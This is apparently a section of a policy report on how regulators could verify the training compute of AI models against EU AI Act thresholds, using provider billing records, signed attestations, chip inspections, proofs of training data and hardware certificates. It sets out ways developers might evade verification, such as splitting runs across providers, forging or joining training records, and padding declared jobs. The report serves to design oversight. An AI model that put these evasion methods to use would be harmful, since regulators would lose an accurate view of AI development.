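Many leading developers own their data centres or have a close financial partnership with a company that does. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave Google as an example of the first, and OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon as examples of the second. Both partners profit from rapid progress, so they have unusually strong reasons to collude on a false report. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. If the simulated results hold up in real data centres, a power meter outside the operator's control would be especially useful in these cases.

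**Several providers or sites.** A provider with several data centres can add up a customer's use across all of them, but it cannot see what the customer rents elsewhere. If two providers each record 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same developer, neither amount exceeds the European threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 does. The developer may not be trying to hide anything, since large companies often use more than one provider.

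Heim and colleagues thought that deliberately splitting a training run across providers would be impractical if the threshold was slightly above existing models. They expected the next generation of models to need about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. This was plausible for a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024, but it does not apply to 10^25 today, because existing models already exceed that. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that training methods that need less communication between sites have also made splitting more feasible, but describes the likelihood of developers trying it as uncertain. Providers could detect splitting by sharing information, but they are competitors, and exchanging details about customers could breach competition law. They could instead each send their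 totals to the regulator to add up.

A competitor can infer a customer's plans from its chip-hours, and detailed activity data may reveal something about the customer's model. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect most customers' confidentiality, but nobody would add up the small, unsuspicious amounts of compute that a developer rents from different providers.

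Requests under Article 91 go only to a model's provider, so a compulsory scheme would need new law. It would probably also need the cooperation of other governments, above all the United States, since Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The EU's top court has struck down two successive agreements on transatlantic data transfers because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

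### Why the records say little about upstream compute

Providers' records cover what a customer ran, but not the compute used to train the model it started from. Suppose a company downloads weights that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on rented chips to train them further. Its provider's record supports only the second figure. The bill would look the same if the company had trained a new model from scratch.

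Another provider may have records of the original training, but the company is not that provider's customer and has no right to them. The records may also be years old. An official would have to identify the upstream developer first and then ask it for the records, so the bills would not help the official discover that a model was built on an undeclared earlier one.

When the teacher is a closed model, its data centre handles requests from many customers on the same chips, so its chip-hours do not show how much computation went into one student's training data. The student's compute provider sees only text arriving. At about four bytes a token, the 10 trillion tokens in the running example come to 40 terabytes, which is unlikely to stand out in a data centre that trains large models. The teacher's owner could count the tokens it sold to each account, but those counts would record API use,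 not rented compute.

### Asking developers to supply the record

Given the legal obstacles, Erben and colleagues consider a voluntary scheme worth exploring. Regulators would encourage developers to ask their compute providers for usage data as proof of compliance, and the providers would be free to refuse.

A developer can ask a compute provider in any country for a summary of its own usage and consent to its release, so confidentiality is not much of an obstacle. The provider already has the billing data, so preparing the summary should take little work. To be useful, the summary would have to cover every account held by the developer and its affiliates, and give the type and number of chips, the dates and the hours. It should also distinguish the figures the provider measured from those the customer supplied.

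Because the developer decides which providers to ask for records, a genuine record from one provider proves that the developer used the hours listed, but not that it used no others. An official could look for missing providers by comparing the records with the developer's total spending on computing. Records from a parent company or close partner would deserve less trust. None of the providers' records would include the upstream compute.

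The scheme would work best for independent developers that rent all their chips and train from scratch. Some of them will be just below 10^25 FLOP, where the Commission receives no figure automatically and an honest developer may want to show that it is under the threshold. A developer with something to hide would not take part. But if most of its competitors took part, its refusal would give the AI Office a reason to demand its cloud invoices under Article 91.

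## Using attestation: signed statements, training records and hardware proofs

An attestation is a statement about a training run that a person signs, or that hardware signs cryptographically, so that others can rely on it. The usage summary a developer can request from its compute provider is a simple example. Stronger attestations depend less on the developer's honesty, but most need equipment that nobody has yet used on a large training run.

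| Attestation, weakest first | Who signs | What it proves | What an official must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's statement | A senior employee of the developer | That a named person vouches for the figure | The officer's honesty and knowledge |
| Assurance report | An outside accountant or auditor | That the figure agrees with the records examined | That the developer showed all its records |
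| Training record, partly re-run | An inspector | That the recorded training produced this model | The tests for forged records |
| Hardware certificate | The chip, using a key built in at the factory | That certain code ran on certain data | The chip's design and its resistance to tampering |
| Compute accounting | Inspectors or chips, for a whole data centre | That no large run is missing from the developer's list | The methods above, and that the official knows of every data centre |

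### Statements that people sign

Under a proposal by Erben and colleagues, a provider would certify that all the items it had not reported separately made up less than 20% of its total compute. It would not have to submit a figure for each item, but it would keep full documentation in case the authority asked for it. This would reduce paperwork more than the work of measuring compute, because the provider would still need at least a rough estimate of the small items to sign honestly.

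The certificate also has to state which counting rule it uses. In the running example, the total under the Commission's rule is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that, 4 × 10^24, went to generating the teacher's text. If the company left this third out of its report, its certificate would be false under the Commission's rule but true under the study's own rules, which don't count reusable text.

A signature makes one person answerable for the reported figure and gives that person a reason to question the engineers before signing. It adds no evidence about the computation itself, and the signer may still know nothing about the part of the figure that comes from an upstream developer.

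An assurance report adds the opinion of an outsider who has examined the records. Accountants offer two main grades of assurance. In a limited assurance report, they state that they found nothing to suggest the figure is wrong. In a reasonable assurance report, they test more and state that the figure is correct in all material respects. Whether an error is material depends on how close the figure is to the compute threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a 10% error hardly matters at 3 × 10^25 but can change the model's class at 9.5 × 10^24.

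Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring to detect active deception. The scale's creators don't consider that level feasible yet. An ordinary assurance report provides much weaker evidence because the auditor relies on records the developer could have forged.

### Re-running parts of the training

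Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training records against what the chips actually did. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy.
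2. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the data in order, the settings, the random seed (a number that fixes the run's random choices) and full copies of the weights from various points in the run, called checkpoints. It gives the inspector hashes of all this.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
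4. The developer loads the real record onto a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. Software there confirms that the record matches the hashes and repeats the training between a few neighbouring checkpoints.
5. If each repeat ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint, the inspector accepts the record and can calculate the total compute from it.

The repeated runs only have to match the originals approximately, because small hardware variations make even identical runs produce different results. The inspector never sees the data or the weights.

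To discover a hidden run, the inspector needs to find only one of the chips that took part. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, a run that crosses a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP and continues to twice that size. Weights saved before the threshold don't show that a run crossed it, so the inspector would have to check about 1,540 chips to catch runs that stop at 10^25. A smaller run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require about 24,300 inspections.

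Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could cover 10 million chips worldwide. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so the same method would need about twice as many inspectors.

The scheme's main weakness is that a developer might forge the record. For example, it could present one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended, and so appear to stay below a compute threshold. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a known seed. But a company that further trains another developer's model can't do this, because it starts from finished weights. The inspector would also need the original developer's record.

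Developers would also have to keep records of small runs, since an inspector who finds only a fragment of a model's weights can't tell how large the model was. Some chips would need an exemption because they do other work, such as climate modelling, that is hard to distinguish from training.

### Proving which data a model trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem of forged records. It defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a set of weights. A checker who also knows the number of active parameters can then use the architecture method to calculate compute from the amount of data.

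"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" proposes two safeguards against false training records. The developer commits to its random seed in advance, so it can't choose a convenient one afterwards. The checker also tests a checkpoint on the data that the record says came just before it, because a model briefly performs unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the checkpoint shows no such improvement, the record is probably false. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on an earlier family of methods.

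A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold would be more tempted to leave data out of the training record than to add it. Re-running the training from a saved checkpoint should expose large omissions, because the recorded data alone would not reproduce the next checkpoint.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider these defences powerful but note that researchers have tested them only to a limited extent. They describe several ways a developer might still cheat:

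- **Joining records.** A developer can combine parts of different runs into one record. If the record has 1,000 segments and one false join, re-running 20 random segments has only a 2% chance of finding it. The checker therefore needs a cheap test that it can apply to every segment.
- **Dishonest code.** The "training" program can overwrite the weights with values hidden in the data instead of learning them.
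- **Data created during training.** In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its data as it goes, so the developer can't commit to a random data order beforehand. This may be an innocent feature of the run, but it removes one of the safeguards.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the tokens the model trained on, not the samples a teacher model generated and the developer discarded. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample of the data to its source, such as a public data set, a supplier or the program that generated it. If the developer ran the teacher itself, an inspector could also repeat some of the generation jobs. Repeating them with a closed teacher would require its owner's cooperation.

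### Certificates signed by chips

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Nvidia's H100 chip has one. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, the chip checks at start-up that its firmware is genuine, and it can sign a report on its state. Baker and colleagues describe how chips could use such features to certify which code and data produced a model. If the certificates also gave start and end times, an official could add up the chip-hours.

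A limited version of such certificates is already available as open-source software. A certificate proves that a job took place, but a developer could delete some certificates or avoid creating them. Proving that none are missing would require firmware that certifies every job and that the chips' owner can never replace.

Enclaves on AI chips may not yet support large training runs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that these enclaves did not support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari repeated the claim in April 2026 but relied on their report, so the claim may be out of date.

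Security hardware also has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related technology. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

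Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger design in which a separate "guarantee processor" shares a sealed case with the AI chip. The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions going in and out, counts operations and signs the results. If anyone tries to open the case, the device erases its signing key. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down. A related design, which spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

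Ansari suggests adapting the H100's existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, so they would be weak evidence against a company determined to cheat.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have used any of these technical methods to verify a training run near 10^25 FLOP. In April, Ansari rated proof of training, on-chip operation counting and the use of enclaves to verify training runs as still requiring research and development. That rating is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

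### Accounting for every chip

A developer may also want to prove that it did not train a model above the threshold. Baker and colleagues call the method "compute accounting". The developer declares every job on its chips, and inspectors or the chips themselves confirm the declarations. If the jobs and idle time add up to nearly the full capacity of the data centre, and none of the jobs contributed to a run above the threshold, the remaining capacity is too small for a hidden one.

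How much "nearly" allows depends on the size of the developer. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 293,000 chip-days on H100s:

| Developer's H100s | Share of a year's chip time for 10^25 FLOP | Share for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A developer with 10,000 chips therefore has to account for more than 92% of its chip time to rule out a hidden run at the European threshold, and one with a million chips has to account for more than 99.9%. The method is least practical for the largest developers, although their main models usually exceed the threshold anyway.

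Without guarantee processors, inspectors would have to rely on power meters and other outside sensors, which can't count operations directly. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could exaggerate its declared work to hide another run. It might claim to have repeated a job it ran only once, or submit code containing calculations it never performed. Inspectors could look for duplicate jobs and check intermediate results, but padded code would be harder to detect.

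### Passing signed statements down a chain

These methods cover an upstream developer's computation only if that developer takes part. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could pass along compute figures within a training run. Each processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, and the next would add its own operations. Receipts for X, Y and Z FLOP would become one receipt for X + Y + Z, and then a receipt showing only that the total is below some limit.

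Companies could do something similar with ordinary digital signatures. Each developer would attach a signed statement to its model or data set, giving a hash of the files, the rule used to count compute and a range for the cumulative compute. The next developer would add its own compute and sign a new statement. The top of the range would show whether the total could exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the bottom would help in applying the one-third rule.

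Suppose A trains a base model, B trains it further, and C then trains B's version. None of them uses synthetic data, so the Commission's two counts give the same totals.

| Company | Its own compute | Cumulative range it signs | Its compute as a share of the lowest possible upstream total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 × 10^24 | 5 to 6 × 10^24 | None upstream |
| B | 1.3 × 10^24, which it gives as 1 to 1.5 × 10^24 | 6 to 7.5 × 10^24 | 26% |
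| C | 1.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 to 9.3 × 10^24 | 30% |

C can tell that its model is below 10^25 FLOP and that its modification is below a third of the compute already used, without learning A's or B's exact figure. But this works only if the ranges are narrow enough. If A would sign only for a range of 4 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, C could no longer confirm either point, because its total could be from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP and its modification could be as much as 36%. Guarantee processors could avoid this problem by exchanging exact figures in encrypted form and revealing only the answers.

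An ordinary signature doesn't prove that a statement is true, so a false figure from A would carry through to B and C. An assurance report on A's figure would help everyone further down the chain.

#### Where the chain breaks

If A signs nothing for the base model, B can vouch only for the 1 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP it used itself. C then has no upper limit for its total, but it knows that B's model took at least 10^24 FLOP, so a modification of up to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP is certain to be below a third of that model's compute. If the Commission accepts a minimum in place of an estimate, C can use that figure as its limit, which is ten times the fallback for an ordinary model of unknown compute. C's planned 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would be well above this limit.

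The European rules exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer can identify the data set by its hash and count no compute for generating it. Data from a private seller is harder to account for, since the seller may not know which model generated it. Petrie and colleagues also consider it an open problem to stop a developer from disguising extra computation as training data.

**A closed API.** The company in the running example would need a statement from its teacher's owner. If the owner certified that generating the 10 trillion tokens took 3.5 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the company's total would be at least 1.15 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the company could also divide that range by the number of tokens and work out that the teacher has 175 to 225 billion active parameters, which the owner may want to keep secret. A statement that generating the tokens took more than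 2 × 10^24 FLOP would still show that the company is over the threshold, and would reveal only that the teacher has more than 100 billion active parameters.

No widely used standard appears to have a field for passing a cumulative compute figure from one developer to the next. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can describe an AI model's training and energy use, and a developer could add a compute figure as free text or a custom entry. The Commission's documentation form doesn't pass the compute figure downstream.

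### Whether the technology is feasible

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for hardware verification range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It recommends starting with other techniques, such as self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect that developers could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use another four years. If work had started in April 2026, the equipment would become common between late 2031 and spring 2034.

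Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and expect inspectors to be able to prevent violations at known facilities. But they assume an international agreement that gives inspectors continuous access and, as a last resort, the power to shut a facility down. A regulator that is only checking whether a company must submit a risk assessment does not have those powers.

The disagreement is partly about whose attacks the hardware must withstand. The UN brief's range of estimates concerns verification between states, which can put far more effort into breaking a chip than most companies can. A company also risks fines and reports from its own staff. Ansari argues that tampering doesn't have to be impossible, as long as it leaves evidence. That is a more realistic standard for a domestic regulator, although Ansari still considers the necessary mechanisms unfinished.

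### Whether it is worth the trouble

Crossing 10^25 FLOP does not make a model illegal, but it gives the developer duties to test and report. Erben and colleagues warn that verification adds cost and complexity, and that companies could see very intrusive methods as heavy-handed. Shavit similarly argues that very strict checks in arms control may make countries less willing to take part.

Shavit reports no measured overhead for the re-running scheme, but says developers would accept 1% much more easily than 20%. For a $14 million run at the European threshold, these rates would add $140,000 or $2.8 million. The higher figure seems disproportionate if the aim is only to check whether a company should have filed a notification. The case for the hardware is stronger if companies buy it anyway to protect their models from theft, as Petrie and colleagues expect.

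Signed statements are much easier to justify, because they need no new chips and use figures that many developers already have to calculate. A developer could also file a hash of its training record when a run ends. An official who later requested the record could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it since, though not whether it was true in the first place.

The problem with the chain of statements is that upstream developers do the signing, while the companies that build on their models get most of the benefit. A legal duty to sign could address this. Article 53(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend Annex XII, the list of what providers must tell downstream companies, as technology develops. Adding a signed compute range to that list would give companies that modify a model a usable figure without revealing the exact total, although the duty would not cover exempt open-source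 models.
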